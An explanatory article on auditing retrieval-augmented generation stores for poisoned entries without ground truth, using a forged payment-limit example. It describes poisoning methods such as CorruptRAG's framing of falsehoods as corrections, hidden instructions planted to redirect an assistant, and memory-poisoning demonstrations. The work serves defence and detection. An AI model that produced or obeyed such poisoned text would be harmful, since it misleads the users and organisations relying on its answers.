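# Auditing a RAG knowledge store for poisoned entries when no ground truth is available

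## How a RAG store is used and what a poisoned entry is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a large language model, which uses them to write an answer. Companies use RAG because a model's training data ends at a certain date and includes almost nothing about their internal affairs. With passages from the company's own files, the model can answer questions about travel rules, product faults or payment limits.

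The collection is the knowledge store, and anyone who can write to it can influence the answers. Security researchers call the deliberate planting of false material "poisoning". An operator can look for such material by auditing the store, which means examining the stored texts themselves. If the operator had a list of the correct facts, they could compare the texts against it. Usually nobody has such a list, because the store is itself the fullest record of the facts the company has.

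### From documents to answers

The operator builds the store in advance. Software cuts each document into short passages, called entries, because a whole document would be too long and too mixed in content to match a single question. Many poisoning tests use Natural Questions, a public set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The store used with it holds about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages of roughly 100 words each (Korn, 2026, *Architecture Matters*).

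An embedding model then turns every entry into an embedding, a list of numbers (typically several hundred) that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and computes a similarity score between the question and each entry. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and an entry about payment approvals at (0.9, 0.4) score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96, while an entry about canteen hours at (0.1, −0.5) scores −0.22. The system keeps the k entries with the highest scores, called the top-k, where k is often 5 or 10. It puts these entries and the question into a language model's prompt, and the language model writes the answer.

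Nothing in this procedure checks whether an entry is true. The score measures similarity of subject and wording, so a question that retrieves one entry will tend to retrieve another that differs from it only in a single figure.

Suppose a company requires approval for any supplier payment above €5,000. Someone adds an entry to the store that puts the limit at €50,000, written in the same style as the genuine policy pages. A clerk then asks the company's assistant whether a €20,000 invoice needs approval. If the planted entry is among the top-k results and the model relies on it, the assistant says no, and the invoice is paid without approval. The real limit appears only in the company's own documents, so neither a web search nor the model's training can supply it.

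That last point matters because a model weighs the retrieved text against what it learned in training, as *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) describes. In the paper's experiment on multiple-choice exam questions, a model with 8 billion parameters answered 42.3% correctly without retrieval and 98.6% with a clean store. When the retrieved documents contained factual errors, its accuracy fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The errors therefore led the model to get questions wrong that it could answer correctly without retrieval. In the payment limit example, the model has no knowledge of its own to weigh against the entry.

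A defender can use a query-time filter, which checks the retrieved entries before the model answers. A defender can also audit the store itself, including entries that no question has yet retrieved.

### What a planted entry has to achieve

Much of the research on these attacks goes back to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which derived two conditions a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the top-k results for the attacker's target question, since otherwise the model never receives it. The generation condition is that the text must lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. Zou and colleagues tested the generation condition by giving the model only the planted text, reasoning that a text that produces the attacker's answer on its own is more likely to do so alongside other retrieved texts.

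They then chose 100 questions from Natural Questions, picked a wrong answer for each, and planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 legitimate ones. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack success rate (the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer) was 97%. On two other question sets it was 99% and 91%. The simulated attacker could not read the store or query the model.

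Weaker attacks in the same study show that neither condition is enough alone. Texts built only to be similar to the question were retrieved every time but succeeded on just 3% of the Natural Questions targets. Texts that the researchers optimised only to steer the model were never retrieved, and succeeded on 2%. Searching the store for entries that lie very close to some question and also determine its answer would not separate poisoned entries from good ones, because good entries also fit that description. For example, the genuine policy page on payment approvals lies close to the clerk's question and answers it.

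The 97% is a starting point from 2024, measured under conditions that favored the attacker. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question and retrieved five, so the planted texts could fill every place, and usually did, leaving the model with little or nothing else to use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question, which has to prevail over four legitimate ones. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 69% of the Natural Questions targets when limited to one text, while the two variants of CorruptRAG reached 95% and 97%.

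A CorruptRAG text differs in that it presents the falsehood as a correction and the true answer as something that outdated sources still repeat. This makes the legitimate entries beside it look outdated. In the company store, such an entry would describe the €5,000 limit as superseded. An auditor cannot tell from that wording whether the entry is poisoned, because companies do revise their limits and a genuine notice of a revision would read much the same.

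Korn repeated the single-text attack on 921 questions in four kinds of system, using a more recent model, GPT-5-mini. For comparison, he planted a plain false passage that gave the same wrong answer without mentioning outdated sources. The attack success rates below cover only the questions that a system had answered correctly from the clean store and for which it retrieved the planted passage.

| System | Plain false passage | CorruptRAG |
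|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG: one search, ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG: the model runs its own searches | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| MADAM-RAG: ten instances of the model, one passage each, debate the answer | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model: works through some 2,600 passages piece by piece | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The design of the system clearly matters a good deal. How much of this carries over to a private store is another question. The recursive system may owe part of its resistance to dilution, since it sets one planted passage against thousands of clean ones, and Korn's test could not separate this from the benefit of its way of reading. Wikipedia also tends to repeat its facts across many articles. A company may have written down its payment limit once, and then a system that searches more widely has little more to find. (MADAM-RAG has a different problem: it failed to give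 a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even on the clean store.)

The plain passage column matters as much as the CorruptRAG column. In ordinary RAG, a false passage written without any special technique succeeded about half the time when the system retrieved it. Its overall success rate was lower, mainly because the system retrieved it for only about 61.5% of the questions.

### What counts as poisoned

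An entry is poisoned if it conveys something false, if someone placed or altered it to make the system give a wrong answer, and if the system can retrieve it and let it change an answer. The entry doesn't need to have changed an answer yet, so the €50,000 entry is poisoned from the day it enters the store, even if no clerk asks about approvals for a year. A planted text that no plausible question would retrieve is a failed attempt at poisoning, although a new embedding model or a larger k could cause it to be retrieved later.

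Honest errors are the hardest thing to tell apart from poisoned entries. An employee who types one zero too many produces exactly the sentence that the attacker would plant. Yang and colleagues list the ways in which stores go wrong without an attacker: data entry mistakes, conflicting versions of a document, misread scans, and old content that nobody has deleted. They had a language model write corrupted documents to imitate such faults. When the faults put false claims into a document, models failed on between 25% and 72% of the questions they had answered correctly from clean text. An honest error can therefore be as false and as damaging as a planted one. The two differ only in purpose, which can't be determined from the text. An auditor who has only the sentence with €50,000 in it can at best conclude that the sentence is wrong, and needs other evidence to establish who wrote it and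 why.

An outdated entry was true when its author wrote it. For example, the limit may have been €50,000 until 2022, and the old policy page may still be in the store. Leaving it there is a maintenance error. But if an attacker uploads the same page again under today's date, it becomes a poisoned entry even though its body is unchanged, because the date is now false.

When a claim is disputed, there is no settled fact for an entry to get wrong. Two departments may disagree on whether the €5,000 applies to each invoice or to each supplier per month, and both may have added their reading to the store. Their entries contradict each other, but neither is poisoned. An auditor who removed the less common reading would be settling a dispute that the finance department should decide.

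A hidden instruction is text addressed to the model, such as a command to disregard the other passages or to recommend a certain product. It need not make any claim about the world. Usage varies, but *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, includes both false or misleading information and malicious instructions under "RAG Poisoning". An audit is better off treating them separately, because a detector can search for commands to a language model, which rarely belong in a policy manual. That search would miss the €50,000 entry, which contains no commands.

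The definition is harder to apply when every sentence in an entry is true. Suppose the company also requires a director's signature for payments above €50,000. An attacker plants an entry that mentions this rule but leaves out the one that requires approval for the clerk's €20,000 invoice, and makes sure the entry comes up first for questions about approval. The clerk is still told that no approval is needed. If the definition required a false sentence, this entry would count as clean, which seems wrong because it misleads the clerk just as a false entry would. It is more sensible to look for the falsehood in the answer that the entry is meant to produce. However, someone who checked the entry sentence by sentence would then miss the poisoning, even with a perfect list of facts. The attack tests by Zou and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues are also of little help here, because both chose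 target answers that differed from the correct ones, so their results concern plain falsehoods.

In the other case, a forged entry later becomes true. Someone forges the €50,000 policy in March, and in September the company raises its limit to €50,000. From then on, the forged entry leads to the right answer. Whether an entry is poisoned therefore depends on the date. This one was poisoned from March to September, and the answers it produced in those months remain wrong. After September it is no longer poisoned in the strict sense, but it is still a forgery. An auditor who compares the store with the current rules in October will find nothing wrong, but the operator still has good reason to replace the entry with the genuine policy and review the payments made between March and September.

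### Ways in, and how far attackers have used them

If a store draws on public sources, an attacker can edit those sources. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate from earlier research that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If software fills the store by crawling the web, an attacker can plant a news item or publish a whole website for it to collect. Attackers can also reach private stores. Korn mentions uploads to a shared repository and the compromise of an upstream data source. MITRE lists email, shared document systems and service desks, all of which may accept text from people outside the company. It names them as routes for hidden instructions, but false statements can enter the same way.

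Insiders already have permission to write to the store, they know the house style, and any document they sign would carry a valid signature. They are probably the most natural suspects for the forged payment limit, because the attacker has to know that the company has such a limit and how its policy pages are worded.

There is less evidence of real attacks than the research literature might suggest. MITRE grades techniques by the evidence for them, and the July 2026 edition of its catalogue rates RAG poisoning as "Demonstrated". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines this as having worked in an exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

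One such demonstration, reported by Fortune (2024), is similar to the payment example. The security researcher Michael Bargury showed how an attacker could send an employee an email that gives the attacker's bank details as those of a trusted business partner. An employee who then used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to look up the partner's details could end up paying the attacker, who would not need to break into any account. Zenity Labs, a security research group that works with MITRE, describes a related attack on a request for vendor bank details, which is now a case study in the MITRE catalogue. In that attack, the attacker also manipulated the assistant's prompt, so it did not rely on a false entry alone.

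Microsoft (2026) reported a related real-world case in which companies hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicked the button, the instructions were meant to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, over a period that Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) gives as 60 days. These attempts targeted the notes that an assistant keeps between conversations, which are much like a knowledge store, but they relied on hidden instructions.

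AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes how coordinated groups that post misinformation for AI systems to pick up once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary presumably draws on retrieved web pages, which would make this a real instance of poisoning through public content, though the claim was crude and any reader could see it was false.

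There is little evidence of attacks on private stores beyond the demonstrations. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that mostly researchers have shown the related attack on assistants' memory, and that attackers do not yet use it widely. He adds that such an attack may involve no malware, stolen credentials or compromised account, which are the traces security teams usually look for. A false payment limit in a policy store would leave none of these traces either, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

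### How to measure a detector

Any method of finding poisoned entries makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose a store holds 1,000 legitimate entries and 10 poisoned ones, and a detector flags 50 of the legitimate entries and 8 of the poisoned ones. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate entries that the detector flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of poisoned entries that it fails to flag, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. Even at a 5% false-positive rate, 50 of the 58 flagged entries are legitimate, because poisoned entries are so rare. In a store of a million entries, the same rate would leave an auditor with about 50,000 legitimate entries to read.

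Most detectors produce a score for each entry, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an entry counts as suspicious. A lower threshold misses fewer poisoned entries but flags more legitimate ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned entry scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. For example, if two poisoned entries score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs to compare. The 0.9 entry scores higher than all three legitimate entries and the 0.4 entry scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

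Some papers report true-positive and true-negative rates, which are the complements of the miss rate and the false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that asks a language model to spot malicious text. Against hidden instructions, it had a true-positive rate of 95% and a true-negative rate of 99%, so it missed 5% of malicious texts and flagged 1% of legitimate ones. Against CorruptRAG, those rates fell to 10% and 80%, so it missed 90% of poisoned texts and flagged 20% of legitimate ones, twice the rate at which it flagged poisoned texts. At those rates, an auditor of the small store above would have 201 flagged entries to read, one of them poisoned.

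## Why one poisoned entry puts the whole store in doubt

Suppose the finance department notices that the company paid the €20,000 invoice without approval, and an engineer traces the mistake to the planted €50,000 entry. The engineer deletes the entry, asks the assistant the clerk's question again and gets the right answer. Closing the incident at this point would be premature, because the engineer has checked only this one question, and someone with bad intentions was able to write to the store.

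The argument for doubting the rest of the store runs in four steps:

1. A poisoned entry carries no visible mark.
2. Nobody except the attacker knows how many other poisoned entries there are, or where.
3. An incident exposes only the entries close to one question. Entries aimed at questions that nobody has asked stay dormant.
4. Deleting the known entry therefore does not show that the store is clean.

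All of this assumes an attacker. If the €50,000 is a typing error, it is a reason to check that employee's other uploads but little else. If there is an attacker, a second false entry takes hardly more effort than the first, and whatever let the first one in could have let in others.

### Why the other entries stay hidden

An unapproved payment, not the entry's wording, revealed that the €50,000 entry was poisoned. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned memory in AI assistants, describes the defending system as having "no oracle telling it which content is false". The researchers did label the planted memories as untrusted to simulate an untrusted channel, but legitimate memories from that channel would have received the same label.

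The engineer can still search for entries that resemble the known one, which works if the attacker used a template. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, tuned a detector to one particular way of writing poisoned passages. It caught 125 of 128 new passages of that kind, but only 4 of 64 in a variant that added natural-sounding cover text. Finding similar entries would show that the attack went beyond one entry, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that it didn't, since an attacker can use a language model to word every entry differently.

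The size of the attack is just as hard to infer. Someone who has found one poisoned entry can't tell whether it is the only one or one of 500, the number that Zou and colleagues planted in their main test. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for tracing wrong answers, starts from the same difficulty. The poisoned texts may be anywhere in the store, and a defender who doesn't know how many there are has trouble deciding how suspicious a text must look to count as poisoned.

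An auditor can learn little about the rest of the store from one incident, because attackers write each text for a particular question. Xu and colleagues planted passages written for certain questions among 600 newsgroup posts on eight topics, then tested whether other questions also retrieved them. The system retrieved the planted passages for 75–88% of the questions they were written for, for 12–38% of other questions on the same topic, and for none of 40 unrelated questions. (With only 40 questions, a true rate of 7% would still produce a result of zero about one time in twenty.) The false payment limit might therefore come up when someone asks about supplier contracts, but an employee asking about travel rules is unlikely to see it. Nor could an auditor infer from the payment incident that the store also contains a false travel rule.

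Someone also has to notice that an answer is wrong. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes a poisoning attack on a system that answers questions about British building rules. The attack reduced the accuracy of the answers by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers in a strongly assertive tone by only 4.3 points. A user who judged answers by their tone would have had little reason to report the wrong ones.

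Deleting a poisoned entry does work for the question that led to its discovery. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers deleted the poison from an assistant's memory and ran retrieval again, and more than 90% of the poisoned answers became clean. They knew which entry to delete because they had planted it. In a real incident, there may be several poisoned entries for the same question, and deleting one moves the next-ranked one into the top-k. Asking the question again quickly shows whether this has happened, but it doesn't check for poison on other subjects.

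### What it takes to examine everything

Suppose an auditor has to find five poisoned entries among the 2,681,468 legitimate ones in the store that Zou and colleagues used.

If an auditor reads a random share *f* of the store, each poisoned entry has a 1 − *f* chance of going unread, and the chance that all five go unread is about (1 − *f*)⁵. For a 95% chance of reading at least one, (1 − *f*)⁵ must fall to 0.05, so the auditor must read about 45% of the store, or 1.2 million entries. The chance of reading all five is about *f*⁵, and raising it to 95% requires reading about 99% of the store, all but about 27,000 entries.

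Sampling is much better at finding widespread poisoning than a few poisoned entries. The planted memories in *Utility Under Attack* made up about 1.2% of the collection, so a random sample of 250 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. But if a sample of 1,000 entries contains no poison, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that less than about 0.3% of the store is poisoned. A store of this size could still contain some 8,000 poisoned entries.

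These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned entry they read. An auditor with a 20% chance of missing each one would have only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of finding all five, even after reading the whole store. To have a 95% chance of finding all five, they could miss each one no more than about 1% of the time.

An automatic detector can check every entry, but it raises false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 26,800 legitimate entries along with at most five poisoned ones. At two minutes per entry, reviewing them would take one person almost 900 hours, or 22 weeks of full-time work. A 1% rate is also optimistic for plausible text. The detector that Xu and colleagues built wrongly rejected 65 of 320 clean items, or 20%. At that rate, a detector would raise about 545,000 false alarms on this store.

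The operator could delete everything the detector flags without checking it. *CleanBase* (2026) found that deleting some legitimate documents by mistake may do little harm if others hold the same knowledge. That is plausible for Wikipedia, but if a company has written down its payment limit only once, a single false alarm could delete the only correct statement of it.

Other methods compare entries with each other to find contradictions. This store has 2,681,468 entries, so comparing every pair would take about 3.6 trillion comparisons, or 114 years at 1,000 a second. Comparing each entry only with its 20 nearest neighbours would take about 54 million comparisons, or 15 hours at the same rate. This is a reasonable shortcut because two entries that give different payment limits should have similar embeddings, but it would miss contradictions between entries whose embeddings are further apart.

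A language model can also read every entry once, which at current prices costs less than one might expect. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and a 100-word entry is about 130 tokens. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* lists the small model GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens in October 2026. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) gives list prices of $2 and $10 for a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The estimates below assume 120 tokens of instructions and a 10-token verdict per request.

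| What the model reads and writes | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry alone, short verdict | $80 | $1,600 |
| Each entry alone, 300 tokens of reasoning and verdict | $470 | $9,400 |
| Each entry with its 20 nearest neighbours, short verdict | $780 | $15,600 |

OpenAI and Google both halve their prices for work that can wait. But reading all 3.6 trillion pairs one by one would cost more than $150 million, even with GPT-6 Luna at its standard price.

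Zhang, Xin and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to assess every text's responsibility for a wrong answer. That takes more work than reading the store once, and an operator might have to repeat it for every incident. Most companies can now afford a single reading of the whole store, however, and checking the false alarms by hand would probably cost more than the reading.

Deciding what the model should look for is harder. A model that reads the €50,000 entry alone has nothing to compare it with. Some tools search for something easier instead. The evaluation described in LatticeFlow's *RAG Knowledge Base Poisoning* scores each document 1 or 0, depending on whether it contains instructions meant to hijack the model. If the false payment limit were the only poisoned entry, the store would get a perfect score, which LatticeFlow says means "the knowledge base is clean".

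### When an operator may examine less

An operator can justify leaving part of the store unchecked only with evidence that the attacker could not write there or that the entries there could have only a limited effect. Without that evidence, any unchecked entry could be poisoned.

Evidence about where the attacker could write helps most. Suppose the €50,000 entry came from a supplier portal that can write to only one folder, which holds 2,000 entries. If the attacker had no other way in, the operator can limit the audit to that folder. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would then raise about 20 false alarms, which someone could check in a morning. Narrowing by source or date works only if the attacker could not change the records and used only one route. A log may show that one account uploaded the known entry, but an insider may have used a colleague's account to upload another.

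When an operator removes entries after an alert, Xu and colleagues recommend the narrowest scope that the evidence supports, because too narrow a scope leaves related poison in place and too broad a scope removes clean entries. The same reasoning applies to how widely an operator searches during an audit. If the operator knows only that an entry came in with a certain batch of uploads, they have no grounds for checking one document from that batch and ignoring the others.

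Evidence about effects is harder to obtain. An operator concerned only with answers that could release money could write 300 questions about payments, retrieve the top 10 entries for each, and examine at most 3,000 entries. But employees will phrase their questions differently, and the results of Xu and colleagues suggest that poison written for one question often isn't retrieved for another on the same topic. The operator could therefore miss an entry that a clerk's wording would retrieve. It would be safer to examine every entry about payments, or at least the top 100 for each question.

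A firm technical boundary gives better evidence than a list of questions. If the payment assistant searches only the finance folder, a false entry in the canteen folder can't reach it directly. The operator can then examine the finance folder first, but still needs to check whether another system copies text between the folders.

A complete retrieval log narrows down which entries could have caused past damage, because an entry that was never retrieved has not been used in an answer. The operator can also use the log to find decisions that may need correcting, such as payments made after someone asked the system about approval. But entries that have never been retrieved may still be poisoned, and a later question could retrieve one.

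Tracing a wrong answer back to its entries also shortens the search, but only for the entries that caused that answer. Some answering methods limit the effect of poisoned entries, but only while the retrieved entries meet the method's assumptions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues report that one such method, RobustRAG, fails when more than half of the retrieved texts are poisoned.

A month without further incidents is weak evidence that the store is clean, because dormant poisoned entries cause no incidents. An operator may still decide that a store of canteen menus is not worth a full audit, even if an attacker has written to it. That can be sensible, but the operator should not record the decision in the incident report as a finding that the store is clean.

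### Copies that outlive a deletion

Even deleting the known entry may not remove the false figure from the store. Two departments may have uploaded the same policy page, and software that cuts documents into overlapping passages may have put the figure into two neighbouring entries. If the original file is still in a shared folder, the next synchronisation will bring the entry back. As Xu and colleagues note, backup snapshots and exports can also preserve a deleted item, so the operator has to record the deletion and repeat it whenever they restore or rebuild the store.

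Deletion is also difficult when the false text is part of a legitimate entry. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes how an attacker can place what looks like a separate document inside a regular entry, so the operator cannot delete the false document directly. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven ways of cleaning an assistant's memory after an attack with 30 planted entries. Some of the malicious text was embedded in otherwise legitimate memories, and no automatic method removed it without destroying the store. Deleting those memories would also have deleted the true facts in them. The study's recovery tool sets such memories aside for a person to review.

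A system makes further copies of an entry when it writes new text from it. LightRAG, the open-source system in He's tests, uses a language model to build a graph of the things the documents mention, with a short description of each. In one test, a filter withheld the text passages of a building-rule amendment that was missing from the list of approved documents, but the amendment's wording still reached the answering model through the graph descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases. The filter could not stop the descriptions because they carried no record of the documents they came from. This amendment was genuine, but poisoned text got through in the same way.

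Choudhary measured how much material derived from bad documents survives an ordinary deletion. He had a language model build a graph from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers. Before any deletion, 32.2% of 300 test searches returned at least one top-10 result that the model would not have produced without the retracted papers. Deleting the facts taken directly from those papers lowered the share only to 28.0%, because summaries and derived links remained. The deletion relied on a complete list of the bad documents, which an auditor looking for unknown poison does not have.

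Rebuilding the graph from the remaining documents removes the old summaries, but comparing the new graph with the old one will not show which items the bad documents had affected. When Choudhary built the graph twice from identical documents, the two versions differed in 29,475 items because the model made different choices each time. A version built without the retracted papers differed from the first in only 6,248. Recording which sources supported each item when the model created it worked much better. Deleting every summary that these records linked to a retracted paper reduced the share of affected searches to 0.4%.

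Many systems also store their answers and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. This saves money, but a week after the engineer deleted the entry, the system may still tell a clerk that a €20,000 invoice needs no approval. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, changed numbers in source documents and then repeated earlier questions. A cache that checked only whether the questions were similar gave wrong stored answers to 35% of all questions in one dataset and 51.5% in another. Additional checks against the current documents cut these rates to 0% and 1.5%, but the cache then answered at most 2% of the questions, so almost all of the savings disappeared.

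*FinCacheServe* (Zeng and Jin, 2026) describes a cache for financial documents that lists the stored answers that depend on each document and discards only those answers when the document changes. In a test with 208 requests and several document updates, it reused answers for about half of the requests and served none that relied on an outdated source, while caches without such checks served 46. An operator whose cache has no such list can empty the whole cache after a deletion.

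AI assistants that keep notes between conversations create another kind of copy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, learned lessons and shared stores as places where deleted content can survive. It also describes an experiment in which an assistant learned new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything the assistant had learned from them recovered more, but not all of it.

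Deleting every entry derived from a poisoned one can also remove legitimate content. Lin and colleagues describe another test in which forgetting 1% of the messages in a set of conversations erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the assistant had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four messages at a time. *MemSecBench* (2026) reports that in about 30% of successful attacks, the repair removed the planted content but failed to preserve legitimate memories.

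A deleted fact can survive even if the system writes no summaries. *MemCut* (2026) examined 456 private facts in the long-term memory of assistants. Its cleanup searched for entries related to each fact and was allowed to delete enough of them to remove all the evidence for it. Afterwards, 48–86% of the facts were still recoverable, and the figure was 59–62% in a system that stored only the original messages. The evidence was scattered across many conversations. The test supplied the relevant leftover entries directly, so ordinary searches would recover less. Still, it shows that failing to find a fact by searching is poor evidence that the fact is gone.

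Those were true facts about users. A planted falsehood starts out with less support, but it can gain some over time. The clerk may write in a handover note that invoices below €50,000 need no approval, and a colleague may add the note to the store in good faith. The note has a real author, a correct date and different wording, so a search for copies of the planted entry could easily miss it. To find it, the engineer would have to search for the claim in any wording.

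## What the entries could be checked against

To call an entry false, an auditor has to compare it with something, called the reference truth. For the €50,000 entry, this could be the signed policy or the finance director's knowledge. A reference truth helps only if it covers the claim and the attacker could not have changed it too.

### Three things that may be missing

An operator who complains of having no ground truth may mean any of three things:

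- Nobody has a list of the correct facts, so the auditor can't tell whether the limit is €5,000 or €50,000.
- Nobody has labels that say which entries are poisoned, so the operator can't measure how many of them a detector would catch.
- Nobody has a trusted copy of the store from before the attack, so the auditor can't see which entries have changed since.

Having one of these would not supply the others. A list of correct facts would show that €50,000 is wrong, but not whether someone planted the figure or mistyped it. It also wouldn't expose the entry that misleads the clerk using only true sentences. A trusted copy would show that the limit changed in March, but not whether the company had really raised it. Labels are the easiest to produce, because researchers can plant poisoned entries themselves and record where they put them. Such labels help test a detector, but they don't show which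 entries already in the store are poisoned.

Checks on the text alone are a poor substitute for a list of facts. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built a detector that looks for command phrases, odd formatting, contradictions and outliers among the retrieved passages. It caught all 15 poisoned documents that contained an inserted instruction, but none of the 15 in which the researchers had swapped a name or number. On a small store of 40 secure-coding rules, it caught 7 of 12 swaps, but 17 of its 24 warnings were false. The researchers conclude that catching such swaps requires outside knowledge, and they suggest Wikidata, a public database of facts, though it does not list the company's payment limit.

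### Experts and authoritative documents

For much company knowledge, the best reference truth is a person. The finance director would see within seconds that €50,000 is wrong, and could say whether the limit had changed or whether two departments read it differently. But experts know only their own subjects, and their time is expensive. At two minutes per entry, one person would need about 43 years of full-time work to read the 2.68 million entries in the Wikipedia store. At the same rate, the 2,000 entries in the supplier portal's folder would take less than two weeks.

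The expert also has to know the fact, because a false entry can seem plausible. In *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), domain experts rated fabricated evidence for false news claims and judged 89.5% of it credible. They agreed closely with one another, so asking a second expert would have helped little. Rating how credible a text seems is less thorough than checking its facts, but a contractor hired to read the company's store could do no more within the payment limit, which is €50,000 at many companies. If an insider planted the entry, the auditor may also end up asking that same insider whether it is correct.

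An authoritative document is one that the organisation treats as binding, such as a signed policy, a contract or the minutes of a board meeting. Such documents can settle facts that are private to the organisation. Once someone has collected the documents, a language model can cheaply check the entries against them.

How well this works depends on how directly the document answers the question. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models about 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale of truth. Standard models relying on memory alone had F1 scores between about 0.1 and 0.3, where F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best reached 0.90. But each summary included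 PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mainly had to pick the right article and repeat its conclusion. An auditor's task is similarly easy if the signed policy states the limit in one sentence.

Models do less well when they have to draw the conclusion themselves. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave small open models 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real-world claims. Each claim came with the evidence human fact-checkers had collected, mixed with unrelated passages. The best single model gave the right verdict on 186 claims. A model three times its size from the same family got 156 right, because it declined to decide far more often. Asking the best model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its score to 196.

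When the researchers then removed the relevant evidence and left only the unrelated passages, the models still gave a verdict on 7–14% of the claims. At that rate, an audit of the 2,000-entry folder without any authoritative documents would produce 140 to 280 verdicts with no evidence behind them, although the models might know some of the answers from training. Larger commercial models are better at reading evidence. SciClaimEval tests models on scientific claims, with tables and figures as evidence. *SciTrue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached an F1 score of 0.845 on its first task and scored 97.4 out of 100 on the second.

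Checking an entry against a document works only if the document is sound, however accurate the reader is. If the company builds its store from a shared folder, the signed policy may be in that folder too, and an attacker who altered it there has changed what the auditor checks against. The auditor should therefore get the policy from the finance director or another source that does not pass through the folder. Many entries have no such document. A note on how to handle a difficult supplier may exist only in the store, and the auditor can then check it only by asking the person who deals with that supplier.

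### Searching the web

Some of the company's entries state public facts, such as a tax rate or a safety rule. An agent, meaning a language model that runs its own searches, can compare these entries with government websites and other public sources.

This costs far more than having a model read the entry. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent checked thousands of misleading articles at an estimated cost of about 18 US cents each, mostly for searches. At that price, checking all 2.68 million entries in the Wikipedia store would cost about $480,000. A 100-word entry is shorter than an article and may need fewer searches, but even one search per entry, at the study's assumed price of 2.5 cents, would cost $67,000 in total. Checking the 2,000-entry folder would cost at most about $360.

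Search improves accuracy considerably when it finds the right evidence. The system in *ClaimCheck* (2025), a small language model with live web search, judged 76.4% of AVeriTeC claims correctly, while the much larger GPT-4o judged 53.2% correctly without any evidence. In the PolitiFact test, search raised GPT-4o's F1 score by 0.50. But 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was checking, so some of the gain came from finding a published verdict. The two Google models that DeVerna and colleagues tested with search did worse than they did without it.

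Fact-checking results on one subject don't carry over well to another. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested the same systems on four collections of claims. The system with the highest F1 score on biomedical claims, 0.70, scored 0.31 on social media posts about the climate. On those posts, language models were less accurate when given passages retrieved by search than when given no passages. Replacing the search results with evidence chosen by people improved accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points across models.

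These systems used models that are now old. In *LiveFact* (2026), the more recent GPT-5.2 recognised 83% of 1,390 false news items from November 2025. Nearly all of its misses came from excessive caution, such as labelling an item ambiguous. Such errors are manageable in an audit because the auditor can pass ambiguous entries to a person. But if the operator deletes only what the model labels false, about one false item in six stays in the store.

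Web search cannot verify private facts. The agent that Huang and colleagues used could not verify claims that depended on non-public data. A search for the payment limit would find other companies' limits and disclose an internal rule to the search provider. Failing to find the entry's limit online would not be evidence against the entry, because the correct limit of €5,000 isn't online either.

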